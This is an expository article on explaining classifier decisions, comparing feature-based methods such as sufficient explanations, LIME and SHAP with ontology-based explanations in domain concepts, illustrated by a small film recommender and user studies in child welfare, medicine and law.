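# Explaining classifier decisions in domain concepts instead of input features

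## Classifiers, local explanations and the vocabulary they use

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts e-mails into "spam" and "not spam", and a hospital model might sort patients into "high risk" and "low risk". People rarely write such functions by hand any more. In supervised machine learning, as described in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020), an algorithm learns a model h(x) = y from examples whose classes are known, where x is a list of numbers describing the input and y is its class. The model often predicts well, but it is also often far too complicated for anyone to tell why it classified a particular patient as "high risk".

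A local explanation gives the reason a classifier assigned a particular input to a particular class, while a global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour as a whole. Most local methods give that reason in terms of the classifier's own inputs, such as a group of pixels, a billing code or a column in a table. This suits the engineer who prepared those inputs, but a doctor or a loan applicant may learn nothing from it. Some researchers have therefore tried to use the words of the domain instead, such as "high blood pressure" rather than a code, or "B-movie" rather than a budget column. However, the translated explanation may no longer be true of the classifier, and the reader may not understand it any better than the original.

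### Features, concepts and ontologies

A feature, which some authors call an "attribute", is one of the input values a classifier computes with. Raw features come straight from the measurement, like the brightness of a pixel. Engineered features are quantities that someone chose to compute from the raw data. For instance, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) describes each of 6,512 chemical compounds by counts of 142 kinds of molecular substructure. Learned features are numbers that a trained model computes internally and that no person has given a meaning. Word embeddings, which turn each word into a long list of numbers, are the usual example.

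A concept is a named property that people in a domain use. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a high-level characteristic of the data "with semantic meaning as defined by a human". Usage varies considerably, and *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) treats a common definition as a problem still to solve. It gives textures, shapes and object parts as examples. The boundary between concepts and features is also blurred. A patient's age is both, and a substructure count is a concept to a chemist but means little to most other people.

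A concept set is a bare list of concepts, such as "striped", "hooved" and "has a mane" for pictures of animals, with no formal relations between them. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations, with logical axioms that connect them. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) uses a small university as its example. The ontology's general axioms, called the "TBox", include that every professor is a researcher with a tenured position and that every researcher is a person with a PhD. Its facts about individuals, called the "ABox", include that Mike is a professor. A program can derive from these that Mike has a PhD, though nobody entered that fact, but it could not derive this from a list containing the words "professor", "researcher" and "PhD".

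### A film recommender

A very small classifier is enough to show what feature-based explanations look like. Papi, Cima and colleagues, in *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm* (2024), describe a film recommender with four features:

- public rating, here a whole number from 0 to 10
- critic rating, likewise
- low budget, yes or no
- famous cast, yes or no

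The classifier recommends a film if the average of the two ratings is at least 5 and the cast is not famous. Budget is also a feature, but the rule does not use it. There are 11 × 11 × 2 × 2 = 484 possible inputs, and the classifier recommends 132 of them.

We want to explain why the recommender suggests a film with a public rating of 10, a critic rating of 10, a low budget and no famous cast.

This example is easy because all four features already have ordinary names. Papi and colleagues point out that, in practice, features often come out of a long selection process and mean little by themselves. They explain the same film with the concepts "cult movie" and "B-movie".

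### Explaining the film by a sufficient condition

One way to explain a classifier's decision is to give a sufficient explanation, which is a condition the input meets such that every input meeting it gets the same class. The condition usually fixes some features at the values they have in this input. For an input v, a set of features X is sufficient if every possible input that agrees with v on all the features in X gets the same class as v.

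The full set of features is trivially sufficient, so people ask for a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call any sufficient set a "weak abductive explanation", and call it an "abductive explanation" if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that other authors call abductive explanations "prime implicant explanations" or "sufficient reasons".

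The standard procedure is simple, and Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, lay it out for two kinds of classifier. Start with all the features. Take one and ask whether the class could change if that feature were free to vary. If it could not, throw the feature out; otherwise keep it. Go on to the next. For the film this goes as follows:

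1. Free the budget. The class cannot change, so budget goes.
2. Free the critic rating. Even at 0, the average with a public rating of 10 is 5, which is just enough. Critic rating goes.
3. Free the public rating as well. Both ratings could now be 0, and the recommendation would fail. Public rating stays.
4. Free the cast. A famous cast would sink the film. Cast stays.

The result is "public rating = 10 and famous cast = no". If the procedure had tried the public rating before the critic rating, the result would have been "critic rating = 10 and famous cast = no". Both explanations are correct, and neither contains a superfluous part. It is normal for one input to have several such explanations. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) adds that they may differ in size, in which case one can ask for the shortest. Here both have two parts, so length gives no reason to prefer either.

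A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change could flip the class. The film has two, the cast alone and the two ratings together. Every sufficient explanation must fix at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, or the class could still flip. Létoffé and colleagues recall that the minimal sets that do this are exactly the sufficient explanations. For the film, these sets are the cast plus either rating, which are the same two sufficient explanations as before.

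This method is attractive because step 2 proves its result for every possible critic rating, whereas a sampling method would try only a few. For a linear classifier, a standard solver can do each check quickly. For a neural network, Rocha Filho and colleagues have to encode every neuron as a set of constraints, which makes the problem much harder.

The drawback is that these conditions can be narrow. "Public rating = 10 and famous cast = no" covers only 22 of the 132 inputs that get a recommendation. Rocha Filho and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, noting that a medical finding that holds for patients of exactly 180 cm and 56 years is less informative than one that holds from 175 to 185 cm and from 50 to 60 years. They therefore widen each value to the largest range that keeps the guarantee. This doesn't help in the film example, because the critic rating can be as low as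 0, and a public rating of 9 is then too low for a recommendation. A better condition, "both ratings at least 5 and famous cast = no", covers 72 inputs, but their method doesn't find it because it starts from a minimal set of features.

### Explaining the film by scores

The other way to answer is with a feature attribution, a local explanation that scores each feature for its contribution to the decision. For modern classifiers, this is the older approach and by far the more popular one.

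Research on expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s already addressed how to explain single decisions. In 2009 Baehrens and colleagues proposed a method that works, in principle, for any classifier. It computes the gradient of a class's predicted probability at the input, which measures how fast the probability rises or falls as each feature changes slightly. Large entries mark influential features, and their signs show whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the probability. Baehrens and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Substructures called epoxides generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic", but in steroids they had almost no effect, which matches what toxicologists had known since 1983. An average over all compounds would have hidden this exception. Baehrens and colleagues also discuss a limitation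 of the method. Where the probability is flat, the gradient is zero, so the method identifies no influential features. This happens with the film, because lowering its ratings slightly from 10 does not change the output.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a classifier's decision by changing whole parts of the input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) first replace the features with parts a person can recognise: words for a text, patches of similar pixels for a picture. They switch random parts off and run the classifier on each altered version. Then they fit a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original and limiting how many parts the formula may use. The formula's weights are the explanation. The formula is a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one so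 that people can read it in its place. In one test, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on unseen posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

A year later came SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one score per feature. They then listed three properties such scores ought to have. The scores should add up to the actual output, a missing feature should get zero, and a feature's score should not fall when the model changes so as to rely on it more. Only one set of scores has all three, the Shapley values, which game theorists had devised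 for splitting the winnings of a team among its members:

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the average output when the features in S have their values from this input and the rest are unknown. The formula gives the change in this average when feature i is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

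In the film example, we count a recommendation as 1 and a refusal as 0, and assume all feature values are equally likely. Budget never changes the decision, which leaves four cases to consider.

| Known about the film | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/11, about 0.27 |
| One or both ratings are 10 | 1/2 |
| The cast is not famous | 6/11, about 0.55 |
| The cast is not famous and at least one rating is 10 | 1 |

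In a third of the orders, the cast comes before both ratings, and revealing it raises the average from 3/11 to 6/11. In the other two thirds, at least one rating is already known, and revealing the cast raises the average from 1/2 to 1. The cast's score is 1/3 × 3/11 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 14/33, or about 0.42. The same calculation gives each rating 5/33, about 0.15, and budget exactly 0. The base rate of 0.27 and the scores add up to the output of 1.

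Those scores depend heavily on the "equally likely" assumption. Suppose that in the real data every low-budget film lacks a famous cast and every other film has one. Learning that a film had a low budget then also reveals that its cast is not famous. If v(S) is the average over real films that match the known features, the scores become about 0.19 for the cast, 0.19 for the budget and 0.17 for each rating. The budget, which the classifier ignores, now scores higher than two features that it uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by this kind of conditional average, then suggest assuming that features are independent to simplify the computation.

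Sarpong and Commey (2026) focus their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, on such choices and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Létoffé and colleagues go further and call SHAP flawed even where the features are independent. One of their examples has two yes/no features and a numerical output. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone determines the output, yet SHAP gives it a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. Their alternative keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 if not. By that measure the film's cast scores 2/3, each rating 1/6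 and the budget 0, the same ranking as before. On trained classifiers the two rankings often differ. Létoffé and colleagues report "essentially no correlation", which seems too strong, since the average overlap (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from near zero for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers.

Part of this disagreement is about what the score is for. SHAP measures how far a feature moves the average output, and a feature can determine the result while moving the average up when features are added in one order and down when they are added in another. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but it is probably not what most readers of a SHAP chart think they are looking at. There are many such readers. The original SHAP paper had been cited over 34,000 times by May 2025, according to a passage that Létoffé and colleagues quote.

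### Faithful and understandable are different things

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the classifier decides, and understandability is how well the intended reader can grasp and use it. Bjøru and colleagues treat them as independent qualities. In the film example, "we recommended this because it was made on a low budget" is easy to follow and may even sound right to a fan of low-budget horror, but it is false. Conversely, if the recommender runs on learned features, a solver might return "component 17 = 0.83 and component 52 = −1.20" as a sufficient explanation. The solver may have proved that it is sufficient, but the viewer still learns nothing from it.

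Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, by which they mean how convincing people find an explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility differs somewhat from understandability, since a reader can understand an explanation without believing it, but the two are easily confused. Bjøru and colleagues warn that people may also find an explanation easier to understand when it confirms what they already expect.

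Asking users therefore will not reveal whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because the highlights show them when the classifier is right, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it decides. An explanation of the film recommender can be checked against its rule, but nobody has a large neural network's rule in readable form, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions from such tests can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

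Even a proven sufficient explanation describes only which inputs get which class, not how the classifier computes the class. "Public rating = 10 and famous cast = no" holds for the recommender's outputs without exception, but the recommender still added in the critic rating. A different program that checked for a perfect public rating first and stopped there could give the same answers on all 484 inputs, and it would have the same sufficient explanations.

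The choice of vocabulary also affects how faithful an explanation can be, as Ribeiro and colleagues saw early. Their patches of pixels are easier to understand than single pixels. But if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present or absent patches can express what it responds to, because the tone covers the whole picture. An explainer limited to patches will still return some of them as its explanation.

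## Why explanations stated in features are hard for non-experts to read

The film recommender's features have ordinary names, and its rule fits in one sentence. Most models in use are harder to describe. In a Colorado county, child-welfare screeners spend five to ten minutes on each report of possible abuse, deciding whether to investigate. A model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflects how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a year of work with 19 of the county's social workers and supervisors, in which they tried out several additions to the bare score. The most useful was a list of how much each feature had contributed to the score. This suited the screeners, who already spend much of their time weighing factors that make abuse more likely against those that make it less likely.

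*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the confusion and distrust about a linear regression model came from its features, rather than from the model or the type of explanation. The model should have been easy to explain, because a linear regression just multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. People had chosen its 461 features by hand, and each had a description in English. One of them read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

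Zytek and colleagues drew this lesson from experience, not from a controlled comparison. But they also worked on online courses, network security, heart surgery and satellite monitoring, and confusion about features was a major obstacle in all five domains.

### What makes a feature unreadable

Some features have no everyday meaning. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked developers to explain an eye-screening tool to nurses and patients. One developer's chart attributed the diagnosis to features such as "image_embedding_973", a learned feature. Another developer printed the SHAP scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Nobody could explain "image_embedding_973" in plainer words without first finding out what it represents, and it may not represent anything a person would recognise.

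Other features have ordinary meanings that their wording or coding obscures. Many models accept only numbers or yes/no values, so developers turn a question with several possible answers into a separate yes/no question for each answer. This is called one-hot encoding, and it produces phrases like "gender is male: TRUE". The child-welfare screeners found "gender: male" easier, and they preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE". Abbreviations such as "M_miss_DOB", which means that the mother's date of birth is missing, are also hard to read. These problems are the easiest to fix, and rewording the features doesn't reduce the model's accuracy because the new wording states the same fact.

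A feature can also summarize data that the reader cannot see. In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians from a children's hospital on a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. The model receives the patient's heart rate during the operation as summary numbers rather than as a curve. These include the standard deviation and the slope of a straight line through the readings, and the explanation labels the slope "Trend". A clinician who reads that a high Trend raised the risk cannot tell whether the pulse climbed steadily or jumped once near the end. All six clinicians wanted to check the original records behind the features that interested them, and one estimated that this would take 10 to 20 minutes by hand.

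Even a reader who knows what a number measures may not know whether it is high. Doctors know the normal range for a pulse, but not for the standard deviation of a pulse during surgery. All six clinicians in Cheng and colleagues' study asked for reference values. None existed for most of the features, so the researchers had to calculate them from the records of similar patients.

Changing a feature's unit can also change how important the feature seems. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that uses an object's length and weight. Suppose, to put numbers on this example, that the classifier adds 0.3 times the length in decimetres to 0.5 times the weight in kilograms and compares the sum with a threshold. Weight seems to matter more. If length is measured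 in metres instead, the same classifier multiplies it by 3, and length seems to matter six times as much as weight, even though the decisions are the same. SHAP scores don't have this problem because they measure changes in the output, which don't depend on the input's unit, but they don't show what counts as a long object.

Finally, a feature can be clear but seem unrelated to the outcome. Some screeners could not see why it mattered that a family received food aid. Another explanation showed that missing dates of birth for both parents greatly lowered the risk, "which I can't imagine is protective", as one domain expert put it. Perhaps the county has thinner records on families it has seldom dealt with, but a feature score cannot show whether this is the reason. In these cases the reader understands the explanation but doubts the model. That doubt may well be justified, since the model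 could have picked up an accident of record-keeping, and an explanation that hid this to be easier to read would serve the screeners poorly.

### Model-ready and interpretable features

Zytek and colleagues trace many of these problems to the fact that developers prepare features for the model and then show the same features to people. They call the form in which the model works best the "model-ready feature space". The "interpretable feature space" presents the information that the model uses in a form that people can use for decisions. Their example is a set of records about patches of forest in Colorado, from which a model predicts the type of tree cover. The elevation of one patch can appear in at least four ways:

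| Form of the feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Elevation in metres | 2,157 |
| Standardised elevation | −2.87 |
| One of several equally wide ranges | Low (1,859–2,525 m) |
| Ecological zone | Foothills |

The model may work best with a standardised elevation of −2.87, but a forester would rather read "2,157 metres" or "foothills". Software libraries have many functions that prepare data for a model, but Zytek and colleagues found few that undo those steps. They list several that would help, such as functions that reverse standardisation, mark values that a program filled in for missing data, and group numbers by distinctions people already make. The child-welfare screeners, for instance, relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager.

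These steps affect faithfulness differently. Converting −2.87 back into 2,157 metres is arithmetic and loses no information. Calling a patch "foothills" does lose information, because patches at different heights share the name and the model may treat them differently. A developer could exploit this. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and raises the predicted risk for Black people. If the developer folds race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", the explanation becomes tidier but hides the effect of race.

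Researchers have paid little attention to what "interpretable" means for a feature. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that refer to interpretable features. Only 30 offered even a brief definition or measure, and only one directly measured interpretability with a user study. Under seven of the definitions, features were interpretable if people had selected or engineered them, or if they resembled features that people would select. "Role of child is sibling is FALSE" meets that standard, although it is hard to read. Zytek and colleagues therefore use separate terms. A feature is "readable" if its users know the words and codes in it, "understandable" if it refers to something in the real world that they can reason about, and "meaningful" if they have reason to believe it is related to the outcome. The logarithm of humidity is readable, but most people could not reason about it.

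### When the raw data are easier to read

Making features more abstract sometimes makes them more readable, but not always. For people who run online courses, for example, Zytek and colleagues recommend combining hours of video watched and homework attempts into "participation".

Security analysts found raw logs more useful than the aggregated features that a model used to detect infected computers. Some malware contacts its operator through internet addresses generated by an algorithm, most of which do not exist. The model's features therefore included the number of failed address look-ups and how random the addresses looked. To decide whether an attack was real, the analysts had to look at the particular addresses, which a count of failures does not include. Similarly, clinicians often got more from the pulse curve than from its mean.

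Analysts talk about log entries and cardiologists about pulse curves, so the words of a domain are not always more general than the features. But raw data have drawbacks. Someone has to pick out the few relevant lines from a very long log. Raw data can also make an explanation less faithful to the model. A clinician may notice a brief dip in the pulse curve and assume that it affected the model's output, when the model received only a mean and a slope.

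### What developers write for nurses and patients

Developers usually decide what an explanation contains, and few of them are trained in writing for other people. Nahar and colleagues studied the explanations such developers write in two experiments with 194 students from a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Most students on the course had already worked, interned or done research as data scientists. Each participant spent about eight hours on explanations for an imaginary low-cost device that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics or patients' homes, and a neural network would grade the disease from 0 to 4 based on a photograph of the eye. Participants had to write a general description of the device and an explanation of a single diagnosis.

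All participants also received a policy on explanations. The first experiment, with 124 participants, used six versions of the policy. Each was either one sentence long or detailed, and said that its purpose was to help people work with the AI, said that it was to preserve people's dignity, or gave no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance. In the second experiment, all 70 participants got the detailed policy, and their grade depended on following it. They also learned that the general description was for nurses and volunteers and the individual explanation was for patients.

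The length and purpose of the policy made almost no difference. Grading made participants comply with more of its requirements, but the explanations remained hard to read. Nahar and colleagues sorted the problems into four overlapping types:

| Problem | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Reader needs machine-learning expertise | 88% |
| No attention to the wider setting, such as what to do next | 66% |
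| Patient needs medical expertise | 22% of individual explanations |
| Unintelligible even to experts, or technically wrong | 7% of individual and 12% of general explanations |

In the first experiment, 98% of the individual explanations marked parts of the photograph. Most used Anchors, a method that looks for parts of an input that are nearly always enough to produce the same prediction. Across both experiments, almost half of the individual explanations did not indicate what the marked areas meant. The general descriptions used many terms like "kappa" and "confusion matrix", where a nurse would expect to read about sensitivity or missed cases. The policy specified an eighth-grade reading level, and only four individual explanations met it.

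The 22% figure matters for any attempt to solve the problem with domain vocabulary, because these explanations already used domain terms such as "neovascularization" and "microaneurysms". Nahar and colleagues accepted such terms in the text for nurses, but a patient is unlikely to know the vocabulary of ophthalmology any better than that of machine learning.

No nurse or patient read any of these explanations, so the 88% is the researchers' own judgement of what such readers would understand. The researchers were well informed, having interviewed patients, medical professionals and regulators and spent two years visiting diabetes conferences. On a sample of 40 explanations, two raters agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa between 0.83 and 1, where 1 is complete agreement), but this shows only that they applied the criteria consistently. Nahar and colleagues concede that they may be more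 critical than ordinary users. The participants were also students without access to clinicians, and their course had just taught them LIME and Anchors, which probably accounts for some of the marked photographs. A test with real patients might well produce a lower figure than 88%, though a list of pixel scores seems very unlikely to do well in any such test.

### What lawyers and judges ask for

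Someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected may want to contest the decision. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether common types of explanation would help with this under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Nine experts answered a questionnaire in the role of a bank's legal adviser, and there were six follow-up interviews. In the scenario, the bank uses a classifier to reject customers with a high credit risk. All the experts saw a global SHAP plot, which averages scores over many customers. Each also saw two of three local explanations:

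- a SHAP plot for the customer in question
- examples of similar applications that would have succeeded, from a program called DiCE
- a rule that led to the rejection and one that would have led to approval, from a program called LORE

Participants complained that the global SHAP plot contained nothing about the customer's own case, and one wrote that a user would need extra training to interpret it. Opinions of the local plot ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". One participant thought it made the model understandable, two thought it might mislead people, and another suggested that plain text would be easier for the average consumer to understand. DiCE and LORE also got mixed reviews. In the interviews, the experts tended to favour text combined with pictures, and one suggested adding detail in layers. Two wanted a justification that gave reasons why the decision was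 lawful, as well as an account of how the model had reached it. SHAP plots don't give those reasons, however their axes are labelled.

This study was very small, and its participants, mostly academics, came from the researchers' professional network. State and colleagues also admit that some of their questions were leading. The experts could say what confused them, but they were guessing when they spoke for the average bank customer.

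In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the GDPR requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should disclose, among other things, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

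The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation must enable her to understand which of her data the agency used, however complex the system is. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

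The Court requires explanations to be both faithful ("actually applied") and understandable ("intelligible"). The sentence about equal weighting was easy enough to read, but it did not seem to fit the decision that lost her the contract.

The judges suggested something close to a contrastive explanation, such as "with a famous cast, we would not have recommended this film". They did not ask for domain concepts. Contrastive explanations work well when the data are things like age and address, but they would work badly for learned features, because people can do little with the information that a lower value of component 17 would have secured the contract. Even with ordinary features, the legal experts in the GDPR study had reservations. A small majority thought DiCE's examples would help a customer contest a decision, but the group considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision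 was lawful and fair.

### Vocabulary or presentation?

Kovalerchuk and colleagues attribute the difficulty to terms foreign to the domain, such as distances, weights and hidden layers. They call an explanation that contains such terms a "quasi-explanation". The term covers most linear models, because the sum of a blood pressure and a temperature has no meaning in medicine. On this view, explanations need to be translated into domain terms.

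Arguably, the trouble often lies in presentation, missing context or a poor fit with the reader's work rather than in the words. The clinicians knew what a heart rate was, but they needed a normal range and a link to the records. The screeners had a few minutes to deal with hundreds of features. The explanations for patients that Nahar and colleagues considered good include one that named the disease, described what it does to the eye and urged the patient to see a specialist, but didn't say why the classifier had chosen that grade. The clinical professionals they spoke to wanted less information than even the good explanations contained. The most useful text for a patient may therefore say little or nothing about how the classifier reached its decision.

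Most of the evidence so far fits both diagnoses, because studies changed several things at once or didn't compare alternatives. For example, "Gender: male" improves on "gender is male: TRUE" in both wording and layout. To separate the two, a study has to change only the vocabulary, or keep the vocabulary fixed and change something else.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to judge whether a classifier had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Beside each digit were three example images from the class the classifier had chosen. One group saw the examples most similar to the digit according to the classifier's learned features. The other saw examples more typical of the class, so that a misread digit looked out of place among them. On a scale from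 1 to 5, where a low number means "the classifier is wrong", the group with typical examples gave the classifier's mistakes an average of 2.49, against 2.83 in the other group. Ratings of its correct answers were practically the same (4.33 and 4.35). The improvement was modest and was measured on only one task. Neither group's examples came with domain concepts, so the improvement must have come from the choice of examples.

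The GDPR study is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its features included everyday ones such as savings and checking accounts, but the experts still struggled. One expert who saw the DiCE examples understood the features well but had "difficulty to understand the explanation model itself". The developer experiments suggest that reducing one of these problems need not reduce the other. When the grade depended on the policy, participants paid more attention to the device's setting, especially in the text for nurses, but their explanations required as much machine-learning expertise as before.

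Even with a normal range, a clear layout and a link to the photograph, a reader would not know what "image_embedding_973" means, so learned features need some translation. The benefit of domain vocabulary is much less certain for features that already have a plain meaning. Testing it would require an experiment that changes only the terms of an explanation and keeps its layout, context and content the same, and none of these studies ran one.

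## Explaining one decision with a formula over an ontology

Papi and colleagues explain a classifier's decision with a logical formula whose terms come from an ontology, and they accept a formula only if it provably fits the classifier. They adapt ontology-based data management, a method for querying databases. A company's data are often spread over dozens of tables with cryptic column names. Experts describe the company's business in an ontology, and a mapping links its concepts to the tables, so an employee can ask for "customers with overdue invoices" without knowing which columns to search. Papi and colleagues replace the tables with a classifier's features, an idea that Croce, Cima and colleagues outlined in 2020 in *Ontology-based explanation of classifiers*.

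### From feature values to concepts

The framework has three parts. The data layer consists of the things to classify, here films, and their features, each of which is a function that takes a film and returns a value. The ontology supplies the domain's concepts and doesn't mention features. The mapping connects the two through rules, each with a condition on feature values on the left and a concept or relation on the right. The conditions can include arithmetic and comparisons, so a rule could require an average rating of at least 8.

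For the film recommender, the ontology has four concepts (PubliclyAcclaimed, CriticallyAcclaimed, CultMovie and BMovie) and two axioms:

- Every publicly acclaimed film is a cult movie.
- Every critically acclaimed film is a cult movie.

The mapping has three rules:

- If the public rating is 10, the film is PubliclyAcclaimed.
- If the critic rating is 10, the film is CriticallyAcclaimed.
- If the budget is low and the cast is not famous, the film is a BMovie.

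No rule has CultMovie on its right side, so a film becomes a cult movie only through the axioms.

These rules work in one direction only. A film with a public rating of 10 is publicly acclaimed, but a film with a public rating of 6 might be too, because no rule or axiom excludes it. Papi and colleagues handle such gaps with models, a notion from logic. A model is a complete assignment of films to concepts that breaks no axiom or mapping rule. The film with a 6 is a cult movie in some models but not in others. The certain answers to a formula are the films that satisfy it in every model. The certain answers to CultMovie(x) are therefore the films with a 10 from the public or from the critics, which make up 84 of the 484 possible inputs. A film with two 6s is a certain answer to neither CultMovie(x) nor "not CultMovie(x)".

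### Weak and best explanations

A formula is a weak explanation of the decision on an input if it meets two conditions:

1. The input is a certain answer to the formula.
2. Every certain answer to the formula gets the same class as the input.

This is a sufficient explanation that uses concepts instead of fixed feature values. A weak explanation is a best explanation if no other weak explanation in the chosen language has a strictly larger set of certain answers. The language matters because a richer one may contain a more general formula. Papi and colleagues use conjunctive queries, which in this example are concepts joined by "and".

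The film to explain has a 10 from the public, a 10 from the critics, a low budget and no famous cast, so it falls under all four concepts. They yield 16 conjunctions, counting the empty one, which every film satisfies. Several of these are equivalent. For example, adding CultMovie to a formula that already contains PubliclyAcclaimed changes nothing. That leaves ten different formulas:

| Formula | Inputs it covers | Recommended among them |
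|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 484 | 132 |
| BMovie | 121 | 66 |
| CultMovie | 84 | 42 |
| PubliclyAcclaimed | 44 | 22 |
| CriticallyAcclaimed | 44 | 22 |
| PubliclyAcclaimed and CriticallyAcclaimed | 4 | 2 |
| CultMovie and BMovie | 21 | 21 |
| PubliclyAcclaimed and BMovie | 11 | 11 |
| CriticallyAcclaimed and BMovie | 11 | 11 |
| PubliclyAcclaimed, CriticallyAcclaimed and BMovie | 1 | 1 |

The last four are weak explanations, since the recommender suggests every film they cover. With their equivalents, they account for 7 of the 16 conjunctions. The best is "CultMovie and BMovie", which covers every film the other three cover. It means that the recommender suggests this film because it is a cult B-movie, and that it suggests every cult B-movie.

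A conjunctive query has no "or", but CultMovie, unlike the other concepts here, covers films with a 10 from the public or from the critics. Without it there would be two best explanations, "PubliclyAcclaimed and BMovie" and "CriticallyAcclaimed and BMovie", just as there were two sufficient feature-based explanations. An ontology can merge such alternatives if it has a concept for what they have in common.

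### Films the vocabulary cannot explain

The recommender suggests a film with a low budget, no famous cast, and a rating of 6 from both the public and the critics, because its average rating is 6. The only concept the film certainly falls under is BMovie, but the recommender rejects 55 of the 121 inputs that BMovie covers, so the film has no explanation in this vocabulary.

A more complicated formula would not help. A film with two 0s, a low budget and no famous cast meets the condition of the same mapping rule and no other. Any formula over the ontology that is certain for one of these films is therefore certain for the other, but the recommender suggests only one of them.

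Most inputs, 463 of the 484, also have no explanation. Of the 132 inputs that get a recommendation, only the 21 cult B-movies have one, and no rejection does. For instance, the recommender rejects a film with two 10s, a high budget and a famous cast, which falls under PubliclyAcclaimed, CriticallyAcclaimed and CultMovie. It recommends the same film without the famous cast, which falls under the same three concepts.

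This cannot happen with sufficient explanations over features, because the full set of features is always sufficient. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call this property "Success" and include it among seven desirable properties. All eleven kinds of feature-based explanation they compare have it.

The shortage gets worse on a finer rating scale. With whole-number ratings, the cult B-movies make up 16% of the recommended inputs. If people could rate to one decimal place, the share would be about 2%, because the mapping still requires a rating of exactly 10.

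Adding concepts to the vocabulary could supply the missing explanations. A concept for films with a famous cast, say "StarVehicle", would explain 242 of the 352 rejections. "WellReceived", for films with an average rating of at least 5, and "NoStars", for films without a famous cast, would together explain every recommendation. But "WellReceived and NoStars" is the recommender's own rule under new names. Whoever added those concepts would have to know the rule already, and nobody knows the rule a large neural network follows. Still, a developer can learn from a missing explanation that the classifier makes a distinction the vocabulary can't express.

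### A low budget is not the reason

"CultMovie and BMovie" is a correct sufficient explanation, but a viewer could easily misread it. A film counts as a B-movie only if it has a low budget, so the viewer may conclude that the low budget contributed to the recommendation. The recommender does not use the budget, so it would suggest the same film with a large one.

The procedure for features removed the budget in its first step. Here we cannot remove the budget alone, because the concept BMovie combines it with a condition on the cast. Dropping BMovie would also drop that condition, which the recommender does use.

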